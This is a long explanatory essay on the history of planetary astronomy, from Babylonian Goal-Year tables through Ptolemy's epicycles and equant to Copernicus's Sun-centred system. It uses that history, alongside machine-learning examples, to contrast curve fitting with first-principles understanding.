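# Curve fitting and first-principles models: what Ptolemy, Copernicus, Kepler and Newton show about scientific understanding

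## Two kinds of model and the motions they had to explain

For about two thousand years, astronomers have built models to predict where the planets will appear in the sky. Claudius Ptolemy wrote the most influential ancient account in the second century AD, with the Earth at rest near the centre. Nicolaus Copernicus put the Sun in the middle in 1543, Johannes Kepler replaced the circles of earlier models with ellipses in 1609, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a law of force in 1687. Philosophers have long used this history to ask what it takes to understand something rather than just predict it. Machine learning researchers now use it to ask the same question about neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting a large set of numbers until their output matches examples.

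Two models can predict the position of Mars about equally well, although only one of them seems to explain its motion. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher Freeborn (2026) trained two such models on Tycho Brahe's sightings of Mars, the most precise made up to that time. The first is a network that turns a date directly into a position in the sky. Training it amounts to drawing a smooth curve through the recorded points on a graph of angle against time. The second network uses the date to calculate where the Earth and Mars are on their orbits round the Sun, and then the direction of Mars as seen from Earth. Both had some success at prediction. The second network also arrived at a period of 687.05 days for Mars and an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern values of 687 and 0.093, while the first contains no number that can be read as an eccentricity.

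Freeborn concedes that the comparison is lopsided. Freeborn built the ellipse into the orbit network, so training only had to find its size, shape and timing. The data also covered only 22 dates, so the comparison is more useful as an illustration of the puzzle than as a measurement.

Astronomers around 1600 could choose between Ptolemy's system, Copernicus's, and Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. According to the website Kepler's Discovery, Kepler judged all three equivalent for practical purposes "within a hair's breadth". Each gave usable planetary positions for a few years ahead and then became inaccurate.

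### The terms

*Curve fitting* means choosing the adjustable numbers in a formula so that it matches recorded data, such as Brahe's positions for Mars. A *parameter* is a number in a model that has to come from observation, such as the eccentricity of Mars's orbit, which measures how far off-centre the Sun lies. In a *first-principles model*, the predictions follow from general laws that were not devised to fit the data in question. An orbit of Mars computed from Newton's laws is a first-principles prediction because the same laws also cover falling stones. *Unseen data* are observations that the modeller did not use to build or adjust the model. Next year's positions of Mars are unseen data, and so is an old record that nobody had consulted.

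A *prediction* is anything a model implies about an observation, such as that Mars will be opposite the Sun on 19 February 2027. An *explanation* gives the reason for what is observed. For example, Mars will appear to move backwards around that date because the Earth, on a smaller and faster orbit, will be overtaking it.

*Understanding* is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about it. It belongs to a person, or perhaps a machine, rather than to a statement. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts fit together, one that makes it possible to predict the data and describe them more briefly. On their account, Brahe had two decades of excellent observations but little grasp of the pattern behind them, whereas Kepler could work out from a few sightings of Venus where it would be on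 later days. Freeborn is slightly more generous and credits Brahe with some understanding, though very little, because he could at least fill in the positions between his sightings. On both accounts, understanding comes in degrees.

### What an observer sees

Five planets are visible without a telescope: Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Each shifts a little from night to night against the fixed stars, usually eastward, through the constellations of the zodiac. The Sun and Moon always move eastward through the same constellations, but the planets sometimes drift westward temporarily, which astronomers call *retrograde motion*.

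Mars, for example, will stop among the stars of Leo on 10 January 2027, drift westward until 1 April, and then resume its usual course, according to Beish (2020), *The 2026-2027 Aphelic Apparition of Mars*. Halfway through, on 19 February, it will reach *opposition*, when it stands opposite the Sun and is therefore up all night. Jupiter and Saturn also drift westward around the time of opposition, when all three planets look brightest, as LibreTexts' *Mars and Jupiter* notes.

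Mercury and Venus never reach opposition. They swing out to one side of the Sun and back to the other, so observers see them only after sunset or before sunrise. They go retrograde while passing from the evening sky to the morning sky. Mercury is retrograde for about three weeks in every four months, and Venus for six weeks in every nineteen months, according to Obliquity's *Retrograde Motion*.

Anyone who keeps records long enough can count these events. The table shows the counts from Florida State University's *Ancient Astronomy* lectures and the average intervals calculated from those counts. Venus and Mercury stay close to the Sun, so like the Sun they go round the zodiac once a year on average.

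| Planet | Years of observation | Trips round the zodiac | Retrograde periods | Average days from one to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 59 | 2 | 57 | 378 |
| Jupiter | 71 | 6 | 65 | 399 |
| Mars | 79 | 42 | 37 | 780 |
| Venus | 8 | 8 | 5 | 584 |
| Mercury | 46 | 46 | 145 | 116 |

For Saturn, Jupiter and Mars, the number of trips around the zodiac plus the number of retrograde periods exactly equals the number of years. The Sun's period somehow enters into the motion of each planet.

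A model of these motions has to account for two separate irregularities. *Models of Planetary Motion*, from the College of Saint Benedict and Saint John's University, uses the traditional names "first anomaly" for the planets' uneven speed and "second anomaly" for their retrograde motion.

Retrograde motion keeps time with the Sun. The Sun goes round the zodiac in 365.25 days and Mars, on average, in 687. The Sun therefore gains a full circle on Mars every

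1 / (1/365.25 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days,

and Mars makes one retrograde loop in each such interval.

The uneven speed depends instead on where in the zodiac a planet is. The Sun shows only this irregularity, since it never turns back. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 5* (2024) points out that summer now lasts around 93 days and winter only 89, because the Sun covers the winter stretch of its path faster. Mars's loops are unevenly spaced, both around the zodiac and in time. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Mars reaches opposition in February 2027* lists oppositions on 8 December 2022, 16 January 2025, 19 February 2027 and 25 March 2029. The gaps are 770, 764 and 765 days, all shorter than the average of 780. In these years Mars comes to opposition in the part of the zodiac where it moves slowly, so the Sun catches up with it early. In the opposite part of the zodiac, the gap can exceed the average by about a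 month.

Astronomers learned to separate the two irregularities by concentrating on oppositions. The planet is at the same stage of its loop at every opposition, so any remaining unevenness in the spacing of oppositions must depend on Mars's position in the zodiac. Twelve of the 22 dates in Freeborn's data are oppositions.

The historian Howard Hotson writes in the University of Oxford's *‘Wanderers’ and the problem of retrograde motion* that, from ancient times until the 1600s, astronomers faced no greater challenge than describing retrograde motion mathematically and finding its physical cause. An astronomer can succeed at the mathematics without making any progress on the physics.

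### Four questions for every model

To see which job a model does, one can put the same four questions to it:

1. What did its maker fit to data?
2. How well did it predict new cases of the same kind, that is, unseen data that arise in the same way as the fitted data, such as next year's positions of Mars?
3. Which new kinds of case did it predict, that is, unseen data of a sort absent from the fitted data, such as the return of a comet or the tides?
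4. What follows from it about what would happen if something in the system changed?

A close fit to the training data is weak evidence that a model will be accurate outside that data. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, trained a network a thousand times, from different random starting values, on noisy points between x = 20 and x = 40 from the curve A cos Bx + Cx + D. (A planet's position changes over time in roughly this way, with a steady drift plus a back-and-forth swing.) Every run fit that stretch well, but the typical error over the whole range from 0 to 50 varied from about 29 in the best run to 185 in the worst, and the quality of the fit would not have shown which runs were better.

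Predicting next year's positions is harder, yet the astronomers of 1600 had three systems that did it about equally well. William Whewell, the Victorian philosopher of science, explained why this can happen in *Novum organon renovatum* (1858). Someone who knows only one class of facts, he wrote, can construct "an hypothesis, or perhaps several" to represent them, and can often keep adjusting it as further facts come in. His example was the theory of epicycles, Ptolemy's small circles riding on larger ones, which correctly predicted eclipses and planetary positions from a false picture of the heavens. Whewell still thought that successfully predicting cases of the same kind as those already known showed the theory to be valuable and to a great extent true.

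New kinds of cases can break such a tie because nobody adjusted the model to fit them. Brahe's records of Mars are angles. Two models that match the same angles may put Mars at quite different distances from the Earth, and a line on a graph of angle against time implies no distance at all. If a model fitted to the angles also gets the distances right, its maker's skill at fitting angles cannot fully explain that success. Whewell's main example was gravitation. Newton's theory drew on the disturbances that the Sun and planets cause in one another's motions and in the Moon's. It then accounted for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow turning of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated to those disturbances.

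Whewell also claimed that no false theory had ever passed this test. That was too strong, since Newton's theory of gravitation passed it and Einstein still had to correct the theory in 1915. It still looks right that a new kind of case is much harder to get right by adjusting a model, because the modeller has no data of that kind to adjust it to. People can disagree, though, about where one kind of case ends and another begins. A Newtonian sees a comet as one more orbiting body, while someone who has fitted circles to five planets sees it as a new kind of object. This is why the third question is about what the fitted data contained rather than what seems novel to a particular theorist.

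The question about changes can also separate models, because every record of Mars comes from one undisturbed solar system, and a model can match all those records without containing any information about what depends on what. If the Sun lost half its mass overnight, Newton's laws imply that a planet on a circular orbit would then be moving at exactly the speed it needs to escape, and it would never come back. The curve through Brahe's positions and Kepler's ellipse would both still predict the old orbit, because the Sun's mass appears in neither. Kutz and colleagues give another example, which is that once people had the laws of gravitation they could envisage landing on the Moon. A table of the Moon's past positions, however accurate, can't be used to predict where a rocket will go.

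Queloz and Beckmann make the same point about students. Two with identical marks may differ in ways that show only when they face an unfamiliar problem or a "what if" question, so a good examiner includes some of these. Machines with equal scores can differ in this way too. The network in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) forecasts planetary orbits accurately without having recovered Newton's law of gravitation.

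Curve fitting and first-principles modelling are the ends of a scale, and none of the astronomers in this history worked quite at either end. Kepler's Discovery likens the systems of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Brahe to regression models, the standard statistical tool for fitting a formula to past data. The comparison is largely fair, but Ptolemy's commitment to circles came from Aristotle's physics, not from observations of Mars. Newton's theory, which is closer to the first-principles end, still needs observations to supply masses and starting positions. A first principle may also turn out to follow from a deeper one. Newton could not explain why gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and Freeborn credits Gauss with a deeper account, in which the rule follows from the way a field spreads out from a point in three-dimensional space.

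Copernicus moved the Sun to the centre, but his model was still a geometry of motions without a mechanics of forces. He built the planets' paths out of circles, including epicycles, and predicted positions no more accurately than Ptolemy had, largely because he relied on Ptolemy's old data. Critics asked why a stone thrown straight up from a moving Earth should land where it started. Copernicus replied that the air, and everything that belongs with it, travels along with the Earth, but NYU's *Two World Views* observes that he had no alternative to Aristotle's theory of motion from which this would follow. From his geometry we can calculate that Mars would come to opposition about every 957 days instead of every 780 if the Earth took 400 days to go round the Sun, but not what would happen if the Sun were half as heavy.

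## Babylonian tables and Ptolemy's circles

The earliest known method for forecasting the planets comes from Babylon, and it works without any model of where the planets are in space. Astronomers at the city's Esagil temple kept monthly records, now called the Astronomical Diaries, of the sky, market prices and the level of the Euphrates. By the late seventh century BC they had begun to reuse old observations as forecasts, according to *Babylonian Astro-Historiography of the Late First Millennium BCE* (Ossendrijver and Waerzeggers, 2025). To forecast what Mars would do in a coming year, an astronomer looked up what it had done 79 years earlier. For Venus, the interval was 8 years. Historians call this the Goal-Year method, after the "goal year" being forecast.

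The method works because of a coincidence. Mars makes a retrograde loop every 779.94 days on average (its *synodic period*), and 37 of these intervals come to almost exactly 79 years:

37 × 779.94 ≈ 28,858 days

79 × 365.24 ≈ 28,854 days

In the same 79 years Mars goes round the zodiac almost exactly 42 times, so its changes in speed repeat along with its loops, a few days later in the calendar. For example, the opposition of 19 February 2027 follows one on 17 February 1948.

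Five synodic periods of Venus take 2,919.6 days, about two days less than 8 years. Babylonian months followed the Moon, and a year had twelve or thirteen of them. Eight such years usually contained 99 months, or 2,923.5 days, so a forecast for Venus should fall four calendar days earlier than the observation eight years before. Several tablets give this rule, "8 years minus 4 days", and one of them may date from the seventh century BC, according to Gray (2009), in *A Study of Babylonian Goal-Year Planetary Astronomy*. Gray also compared the surviving forecasts with the old observations behind them and found that the Babylonians had shifted the dates by very nearly the amounts modern calculation requires.

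Babylonian astronomers used two periods each for Mars and Jupiter. For Mars, they used 79 years to forecast events such as its first appearance after a time when it was not visible, and 47 years to forecast when it would pass certain reference stars. For Jupiter, they used 71 and 83 years. Steele (2007) interprets the double periods as an attempt at greater accuracy.

After the fourth century BC, Babylonian astronomers developed methods that no longer needed an old record for every forecast. From one starting date and position, they could compute a long run of future events, mostly by adding and subtracting quantities that rose and fell at a constant rate between fixed limits. These methods used longer and more accurate periods than before. One period for Mars was 284 years, the sum of three 79-year periods and one 47-year period. One for Venus was 1,151 years, in which the planet completes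 720 synodic periods (*A 1151-Year Quasi-Commensurability of the Solar System*, 2026).

None of this requires a geometrical model of the heavens. Gardner, in *Realism and Instrumentalism in Pre-Newtonian Astronomy*, finds no evidence that the Babylonians had a geometrical theory, though he grants that they may have had one that was lost or never written down, and calls their astronomy "only a set of prediction-techniques in the literal sense". It is about as close to pure curve fitting as astronomy has come. The blog post *From Kepler to Ptolemy 1* points out that one can compare the Babylonian rules with later models only numerically, because the rules contain no orbits or distances.

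One tablet from the city of Uruk lists periods for the planets, including 79 and 47 years for Mars, as a way to calculate "rain and flood". A method based on recurrence doesn't explain why it should work for Mars and not for a river.

### Ptolemy's model of Mars

Greek astronomers wanted a geometrical model from which they could calculate a planet's position at any moment. Ptolemy produced the first satisfactory one in the *Almagest*, a textbook of mathematical astronomy written in Alexandria around AD 150. *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?* (Díez, Recio and Carman, 2022) describes how astronomers arrived at it in three steps.

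The first step was to put Mars on a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre travels round a large circle, the *deferent*, with the Earth at the middle. Mars's position is then the sum of two rotating arrows. The first runs from the Earth to the centre of the epicycle and turns once in 687 days. The second runs from there to Mars and turns once a year. Ptolemy gave every deferent a radius of 60 units, and on that scale the epicycle of Mars has a radius of 39.5. If t is the number of days since the arrows last pointed the same way, then

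x = 60 cos(0.524° × t) + 39.5 cos(0.986° × t)

y = 60 sin(0.524° × t) + 39.5 sin(0.986° × t)

The second arrow makes the loops. Every 780 days the two arrows point in opposite directions, which puts Mars on the inner side of its epicycle. The first arrow then carries Mars forward at a rate of 60 × 0.524 = 31.4 and the second carries it backward at 39.5 × 0.986 = 38.9, so its net motion is backward. Mars is then only 20.5 units from the Earth and appears to drift westward by about 0.37° a day. The second arrow always stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the *mean Sun*, an imaginary Sun that moves at constant speed. This keeps the loops in time with the Sun, but the model doesn't explain why they should be.

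With the Earth at the centre of the deferent, every loop has the same width and the loops are evenly spaced around the zodiac. Real loops vary in both width and spacing, so the second step was to move the centre of the deferent away from the Earth. The epicycle then looks smaller and slower on the far side than on the near side, and the model gets the times and places of the loops about right. Their widths are still wrong, by several degrees near the closest and farthest points of the deferent.

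A single offset determines how much both the epicycle's distance from the Earth and its apparent speed vary. If the centre lies 10% of the radius from the Earth, the distance varies by 10% either way, and the speed by roughly the same proportion. Matching the motion of Mars requires about twice as much variation in speed as in distance. An offset large enough to space the loops correctly therefore brings the epicycle too close on one side and takes it too far away on the other.

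Ptolemy's solution, the third step, was the *equant*, a second off-centre point on the opposite side of the deferent's centre from the Earth and as far from that centre as the Earth is. The epicycle's centre stays on the deferent, but its angular speed is constant as seen from the equant. For Mars each offset is 6 units. On the far side, the epicycle's centre is 54 units from the equant and 66 from the Earth, so from the Earth it appears to move at 54/66, or 82%, of its average speed. On the near side it appears to move at 66/54, or 122%. Its distance from the Earth varies by only 10% either way, while its apparent speed varies by about 20%.

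In the full model, with all angles measured from the direction of the deferent's farthest point, the position of Mars is

x = 6 + 60 cos a + 39.5 cos s

y = 60 sin a + 39.5 sin s

Here s is the direction of the mean Sun, and a is the angle of the epicycle's centre as seen from the centre of the deferent. The angle a satisfies sin(m − a) = 0.1 sin m, where m is the angle at the equant and grows by a steady 0.524° a day. The direction of the point (x, y) is the predicted direction of Mars.

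The equant was a very good idea, although it offended later astronomers, including Copernicus, because they held that motion in a circle should be uniform about the circle's own centre. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Ptolemy* (2008), a planet moving by this rule stays within 10′ of its direction on a Kepler ellipse, even for Mars. Ptolemy's offset for Mars, 6 in 60 or 0.100, is near the modern eccentricity of 0.093.

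### Fitting the model to four observations

Since Ptolemy fixed the deferent's radius by convention and tied the second arrow to the Sun, there are only five numbers left to find for Mars. They are the time Mars takes to go round the zodiac, its position on some starting date, the size of the offset, the direction of the offset, and the radius of the epicycle.

The first came from Babylon. Ptolemy quotes period relations for the planets from Hipparchus, a Greek astronomer of the second century BC, and all of them are Babylonian. Ptolemy then made small corrections to them.

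For the next three numbers he used three oppositions. When Mars stands opposite the mean Sun, the Earth, the epicycle's centre and Mars lie on one line, so the direction of Mars is also the direction of the epicycle's centre, whatever the epicycle's size. Three dated directions are just enough to fix three unknowns. The equant prevents a direct solution, so Ptolemy began by assuming that it coincided with the centre of the deferent. This gave him a rough offset and direction, from which he calculated corrections to his data, and he repeated the process until the answers stopped changing. He then used a fourth observation, away from opposition, to find the size of the epicycle. He already knew where its centre was and which way the second arrow pointed, so he only had to calculate how long the arrow must be to reach the line of sight to Mars.

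Ptolemy is the first astronomer known to have shown how to turn specific, dated observations into the numbers of a model, according to the history *From Eudoxus to Einstein*. His procedure needs very few observations. An obvious weakness is that, with four observations for four unknowns, any mistake in an observation goes straight into the model. But every other sighting of Mars, past or future, can then test the model, because it was not used to build it. Ptolemy seems to have thought of it in this way himself. He assumed the off-centre deferent of Mars rather than deriving it from observations, and took the agreement between calculated and observed positions as his justification.

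The form of the model also limited what Ptolemy could adjust. The models for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn have the same form, and Venus differs only in that its first arrow follows the Sun and its second turns at the planet's own rate. In all four, the deferent's centre lies exactly halfway between the Earth and the equant. A freer model could have set the equant's distance separately for each planet or used a path of a different shape.

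Mercury is the exception. It is the hardest of the five planets to observe, and Ptolemy relied too much on poor data. He added a mechanism that varied the offset, and so, as *From Eudoxus to Einstein* puts it, reproduced erroneous data accurately. He complicated this model to fit mistakes, which is what the popular story says all his followers did.

### The errors of 1500 and the myth of added epicycles

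Johannes Stoeffler was the most successful maker of planetary tables in the early sixteenth century. In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, Gingerich (1975) compared the planetary positions in Stoeffler's tables, and in the earlier tables they continued, with modern calculations of the true positions. The error for Mars sometimes reached 5°, ten times the width of the full Moon. Copernicus knew of such errors. Gingerich writes in Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments* that in 1503 Saturn was a degree and a half ahead of the tables and Mars was two degrees behind.

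Some of the trouble came from small errors in rates, which add up over time. Ptolemy's year was about 6½ minutes too long, which comes to six days over the 1,350 years to 1500. His rate for precession, the slow shift of the equinoxes against the stars, was 1° a century instead of 1° in about 72 years, mostly because of the same mistake about the Sun. Other numbers were already out of date when he used them. He put the Sun's farthest point at 65°30′ from the spring equinox, as Hipparchus had three centuries earlier, and concluded that it never moved. By Ptolemy's time it was at about 70°.

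New observations can correct drift if astronomers recognise it. When later astronomers measured precession again and got a faster rate, many concluded that the rate varied, although the discrepancy came from an error in the old value. The Alfonsine Tables, drawn up in Spain in the thirteenth century, therefore include a slow oscillation in the precession.

Other errors came from the form of the model, and no choice of numbers could have removed them all. Díez and colleagues point out that Ptolemy used the mean Sun as his marker instead of the real one, and that he gave the epicycle a single centre when it needed its own equant. The epicycle stands in for the Earth's orbit, on which the speed also varies. Faults like these produce errors that vary with the planet's position instead of building up over the centuries. The errors also look larger when Mars is near the Earth. In Ptolemy's model,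 Mars is 20.5 units away at an average opposition and 14.5 at the closest, so a displacement that would look like 1° at 60 units looks like 3° or 4°.

Gingerich does not divide the 5° between the two causes. But tables based on Copernicus's new parameters were still off by nearly 5° for Mars in 1625, which suggests that the old parameters were not the only cause.

Medieval astronomers did not add more epicycles. According to a common story, they kept adding circles to match better observations until the system was ready to collapse. Gingerich found an edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that put the number at forty to sixty epicycles for each planet. Another version gives Ptolemy eighty circles in all and Copernicus thirty-four. The historian Thomas Kuhn wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that astronomy's complexity had been increasing far more rapidly than its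 accuracy.

Gingerich tested the story by recomputing the Alfonsine Tables. He found that they used one off-centre deferent, one equant and one epicycle for each outer planet, and that nearly all the numbers were Ptolemy's. He then used the tables to generate daily positions for three centuries. These matched Stoeffler's published positions so closely that Stoeffler must have used the same simple model. Someone who sold tables would surely have used a better model if one had existed. Astronomers also had little data to fit extra circles to, since almost no recorded observations survive from before 1450. For motion along the zodiac alone, Ptolemy used 15 circles and Copernicus used 18.

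For more than a thousand years, astronomers hardly adjusted Ptolemy's model, which had a handful of parameters per planet. Scientists still use "too many epicycles" as an insult for a theory that its makers have patched until it fits, but the historical failing was closer to the opposite. Whether enough circles could fit any path is a separate, mathematical question.

### Whether Ptolemy believed in his circles

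Because Ptolemy's models yield angles, many readers have taken him for an instrumentalist, someone who treats a theory as a tool for prediction that need not be true. The *Almagest* gives some support to this reading. Ptolemy says that he cannot measure the distances of the planets, and he takes their order from tradition. He also notes that an off-centre circle and a suitable epicycle give exactly the same motion for the Sun, and he chooses the off-centre circle because it is simpler. Gardner argues that this choice makes sense only if Ptolemy thought the two models had the same real content, namely the angles, since someone who believed the circles were real ought to have asked which one existed.

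His later book, the *Planetary Hypotheses*, is very hard to read in this way. He turns the circles into solid bodies, and argues that a planet needs only a drum-shaped slice of a sphere to carry it, not the whole sphere. He also argues that nature contains no vacuum and nothing useless, so he nests the planets' shells with no gaps between them, which makes the greatest distance of each planet the least distance of the next. Since the *Almagest* gives the distance of the Moon and the ratio of greatest to least distance for each planet, he could calculate the size of the whole system.

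This gave Ptolemy something to check, because the shells of Mercury and Venus had to fit between the Moon and the Sun, and he had already worked out the Sun's distance independently from eclipses. The top of Venus's shell came out very close to the bottom of the Sun's, which he regarded as striking support for his system. The agreement was a coincidence, since his distance for the Sun, 1,210 Earth radii, was about twenty times too small. Gardner adds that Ptolemy had to adjust some parameters to get the agreement.

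Gardner concludes that Ptolemy was ambivalent, or at least that the evidence is ambiguous. Díez and colleagues think he hardly qualifies as an instrumentalist. Their view seems stronger, because Ptolemy worried about empty space between the shells, and he would have had no reason to if he only wanted to calculate angles.

Ptolemy believed in the spheres, but this did not give him a mechanics. In the *Planetary Hypotheses* he writes that the heavenly bodies "suffer no influence from without", and that each planet's motions follow from its own essence, like will and understanding in human beings. In his model, Mars's second arrow stays parallel to the direction of the mean Sun, but the Sun does not cause this, and Mars would move the same way if the Sun vanished.

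### Predictions of a new kind

Ptolemy's astronomy had consequences beyond the angles he fitted, the clearest of which concerns the length of the day. Hipparchus had fitted a circle to the Sun's motion using two numbers, a spring of 94½ days and a summer of 92½, and found that the Earth must lie off-centre by 1/24 of the radius. Ptolemy kept this model. Together with the tilt of the Sun's path, it implies that the time from one noon to the next varies slightly through the year, so a sundial gains and loses against a steady clock. The accumulated difference never exceeds about half an hour. According to *From Eudoxus to Einstein*, Greek astronomers deduced this effect from the theory rather than from observation.

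Carman and Díez (2015), in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?*, argue that Ptolemy's theory made several successful new predictions. They see this as a problem for philosophers who hold that the parts of a theory responsible for such predictions must be at least roughly true and survive in later theories. For Mars, their example is brightness. An epicycle turning in either direction can produce the path of a retrograde loop, and Ptolemy chose the direction that matched Mars's changes of speed. That choice puts Mars on the inner side of the epicycle during its loop, where it is closest to the Earth and should look brightest, as it does. Díez and colleagues add that, because the deferent is off-centre, Mars comes closer at some oppositions than at others and should look brighter at those.

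Ptolemy fitted his model to angles, but it also got the relative distances of Mars right. In the model, Mars's distance from Earth ranges from 14.5 to 105.5 units, a ratio of about 7, and the true ratio is almost the same.

It is less certain how new the brightening was. Carman and Díez hold that the historical record shows Ptolemy did not use it to build the model. Gardner, following an earlier historian, says Ptolemy relied partly on the assumption that Mars is brightest when it moves backward. *The planetary increase of brightness during retrograde motion* (2015) is subtitled "An explanandum constructed ad explanantem", meaning a fact constructed to suit its explanation. The difference between one opposition and another looks like a safer case. Díez and colleagues say nobody could have detected this difference without a telescope, which is true of Mars's apparent size but not of its brightness.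 Mars outshone Jupiter at its very close opposition in 2003, but at its opposition in February 2027 it will be fainter than Sirius. Even so, there is no sign that Ptolemy used this difference.

The Moon is the plainest failure. Hipparchus had given it a simple epicycle, which worked at new and full moon because he had fitted it to eclipses. Ptolemy found that it failed in between. The epicycle can shift the Moon by at most about 5° from its average position at new and full moon, but at half moon the observed shift reached 7°40′. To make the epicycle look bigger, he added a crank that pulls it towards the Earth at half moon, from a distance of 60 units to about 39. With an epicycle of radius 5.25, the largest shift is then

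arcsin(5.25/60) ≈ 5.0° at new and full moon

arcsin(5.25/39.4) ≈ 7.7° at half moon

The refined model predicts the Moon's direction very well, but it also makes the Moon's distance vary from about 64 Earth radii to about 33. The Moon should then sometimes look nearly twice as wide as at other times, and anyone can see that it doesn't. Ptolemy took the distances as real and used them to calculate how far the Moon's apparent position shifts with the observer's place on the Earth. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, the objection seems never to have occurred to him. He needed the Moon's apparent size only for eclipses, which happen at new and full moon, when the crank has no effect.

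## Copernicus: similar predictions, fewer coincidences

Ptolemy gave no reason why the second arrow in his models of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn always stayed parallel to the line from the Earth to the mean Sun. Copernicus found a reason in *De revolutionibus* (*On the Revolutions*, 1543), where he proposed that the Earth travels round the Sun once a year. An observer on a moving Earth sees the Earth's own motion mixed into the apparent motion of every planet.

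### The Earth's orbit inside Ptolemy's epicycles

Let M be the arrow from the Sun to Mars, and E the arrow from the Sun to the Earth. The arrow from the Earth to Mars is then

M − E

because one can get from the Earth to Mars by going first to the Sun (−E) and then out to Mars (M). Arrows add up to the same total in either order, so one can also start at the Earth, draw M first, and attach −E to its tip. M turns once in 687 days. −E turns once a year and always points in the direction of the Sun as seen from the Earth. These are Ptolemy's two arrows. His deferent for Mars is Mars's orbit round the Sun, and his epicycle is the Earth's orbit in disguise.

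The same subtraction works for Venus and Mercury. Ptolemy always used the larger circle as the deferent, and these planets have smaller orbits than the Earth, so their deferent is the Earth's orbit and their epicycle is the planet's own. *Modeling the History of Astronomy* (2013) explains these correspondences for students, along with a computer program that shows that the simplified systems give the same view from the Earth.

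Ptolemy set the radius of every deferent to 60, which made the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn look like three different circles and hid the one they have in common. *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* (2015) points out that he could determine only the ratio of epicycle to deferent from angles. For example, doubling both of Saturn's circles leaves its path in the sky unchanged (*Ptolemy's cosmos, to scale*). *Der Stern von Bethlehem* (2025) describes Copernicus's basic achievement for the outer planets as undoing Ptolemy's choice in two steps. He swapped the deferent with the epicycle, then rescaled each planet's model until the circle that stands for the yearly motion had the same size in all of them.

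The numbers in the *Almagest* are enough to calculate each planet's distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as the unit. For an outer planet, the distance is the radius of the deferent divided by that of the epicycle. For an inner planet, it is the radius of the epicycle divided by that of the deferent.

| Planet | Ptolemy's epicycle (deferent = 60) | Calculation | Distance from the Sun | Modern value |
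|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 22.5 | 22.5 / 60 | 0.375 | 0.387 |
| Venus | 43.17 | 43.17 / 60 | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Mars | 39.5 | 60 / 39.5 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Jupiter | 11.5 | 60 / 11.5 | 5.22 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 6.5 | 60 / 6.5 | 9.23 | 9.54 |

All five come within about 3% of the modern distances. Ptolemy had fitted these ratios to angles, but they also gave a fairly accurate plan of the solar system, which nobody is known to have worked out from his book for fourteen centuries. The calculation also works in reverse. *From heliocentrism to epicycles* (2022) starts from the simplest Sun-centred circles and derives epicycles surprisingly close in size to Ptolemy's.

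### What follows from one moving Earth

In Copernicus's model, Mars seems to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it. The Earth overtakes an outer planet by passing between it and the Sun, so outer planets can only be retrograde around opposition. In Ptolemy's model, they are retrograde then because he set the period and starting direction of each one's epicycle to make this happen.

*From Kepler to Ptolemy 6* asks why Jupiter's epicycle in Ptolemy's system should turn in one year rather than 4.86. Nothing in the system rules out 4.86 years, or explains why the one-year period belongs to the epicycle for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn but to the deferent for Mercury and Venus.

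Overtaking also explains the old counts of retrograde periods. In 79 years the Earth goes round the Sun 79 times and Mars 42 times, so the Earth overtakes Mars 79 − 42 = 37 times, which is the number of retrograde periods observers count. Venus moves faster than the Earth and overtakes it 5 times in 8 years, so it must complete 8 + 5 = 13 orbits in that time, one every 225 days. The same reasoning gives Mercury an orbit of 88 days.

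These periods increase with the distances in the table, from Mercury's 88 days through the Earth's 365 days to Saturn's 29½ years. In Ptolemy's system the Sun, Venus and Mercury all take a year on average to go round the zodiac, so astronomers could not use their periods to tell which was nearest to the Earth. Copernicus emphasized the new pattern, though Gardner points out that it was not independent evidence, since Copernicus had used his own theory to calculate the distances.

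Copernicus also explained why Jupiter's loops are bigger than Saturn's and smaller than Mars's. The loops result from the Earth's motion around its orbit, and the effect is smaller for more distant planets. With Ptolemy's figures, it can shift Mars by up to 41° from its average direction, Jupiter by 11° and Saturn by 6°. Kepler later added that the theory explains why the Sun and Moon never turn back. The Sun's apparent motion comes entirely from the Earth's orbit, and the Moon travels along with the Earth, so neither has an additional yearly motion that would make it loop.

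According to Gardner, Copernicus thought the planetary distances were his most important gain. Ptolemy's distances depended on his assumption that the planets' shells were packed without gaps, which had almost no support from observation. Copernicus compared the resulting system to a figure an artist has assembled from the hands, feet and head of different bodies. Copernicus's pupil Georg Joachim Rheticus said that under the old hypotheses anyone could put Saturn below the Sun, as long as its two circles kept their proportions. That was a little unfair, because it ignored the packed shells.

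None of this reduces the number of parameters needed to predict angles. In the simplest version, with plain circles, Ptolemy needs a size ratio, a rate and a starting direction for each of five planets, plus a rate and a starting direction for the Sun, or 17 numbers. Copernicus needs five ratios, and a rate and a starting direction for each of six planets, which is also 17. But Ptolemy gets down to 17 only by tying one arrow of every planet to the Sun. Without those five ties he would need 27. He knew the ties from observation and built them in, whereas in Copernicus's system they follow from the Earth having a single orbit. If the Earth stopped in its orbit, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn would all stop looping at once, but in Ptolemy's system three separate epicycles would have to stop.

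Historians disagree about what kind of argument this is. Gingerich calls Copernicus's idea "a grand aesthetic view of the structure of the Universe", and Kuhn thought Copernicus appealed only to his readers' aesthetic sense. Gardner replies that "harmony" was Copernicus's word for a kind of evidence. Copernicus derived what observers see of each planet from that planet's own orbit and one shared hypothesis, that the Earth moves. If the Earth did not move, each of the five orbits would need an error that cancelled that mistake for the predictions to match observations.

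Gardner concedes that Ptolemy could have said the same of his resting Earth, which also enters into every derivation. That reply seems weak, because a resting Earth does not help produce the loops, which Ptolemy had to add separately for each planet. Statisticians later took up the question of how much such economy should raise confidence in a theory.

### Why the predictions hardly improved

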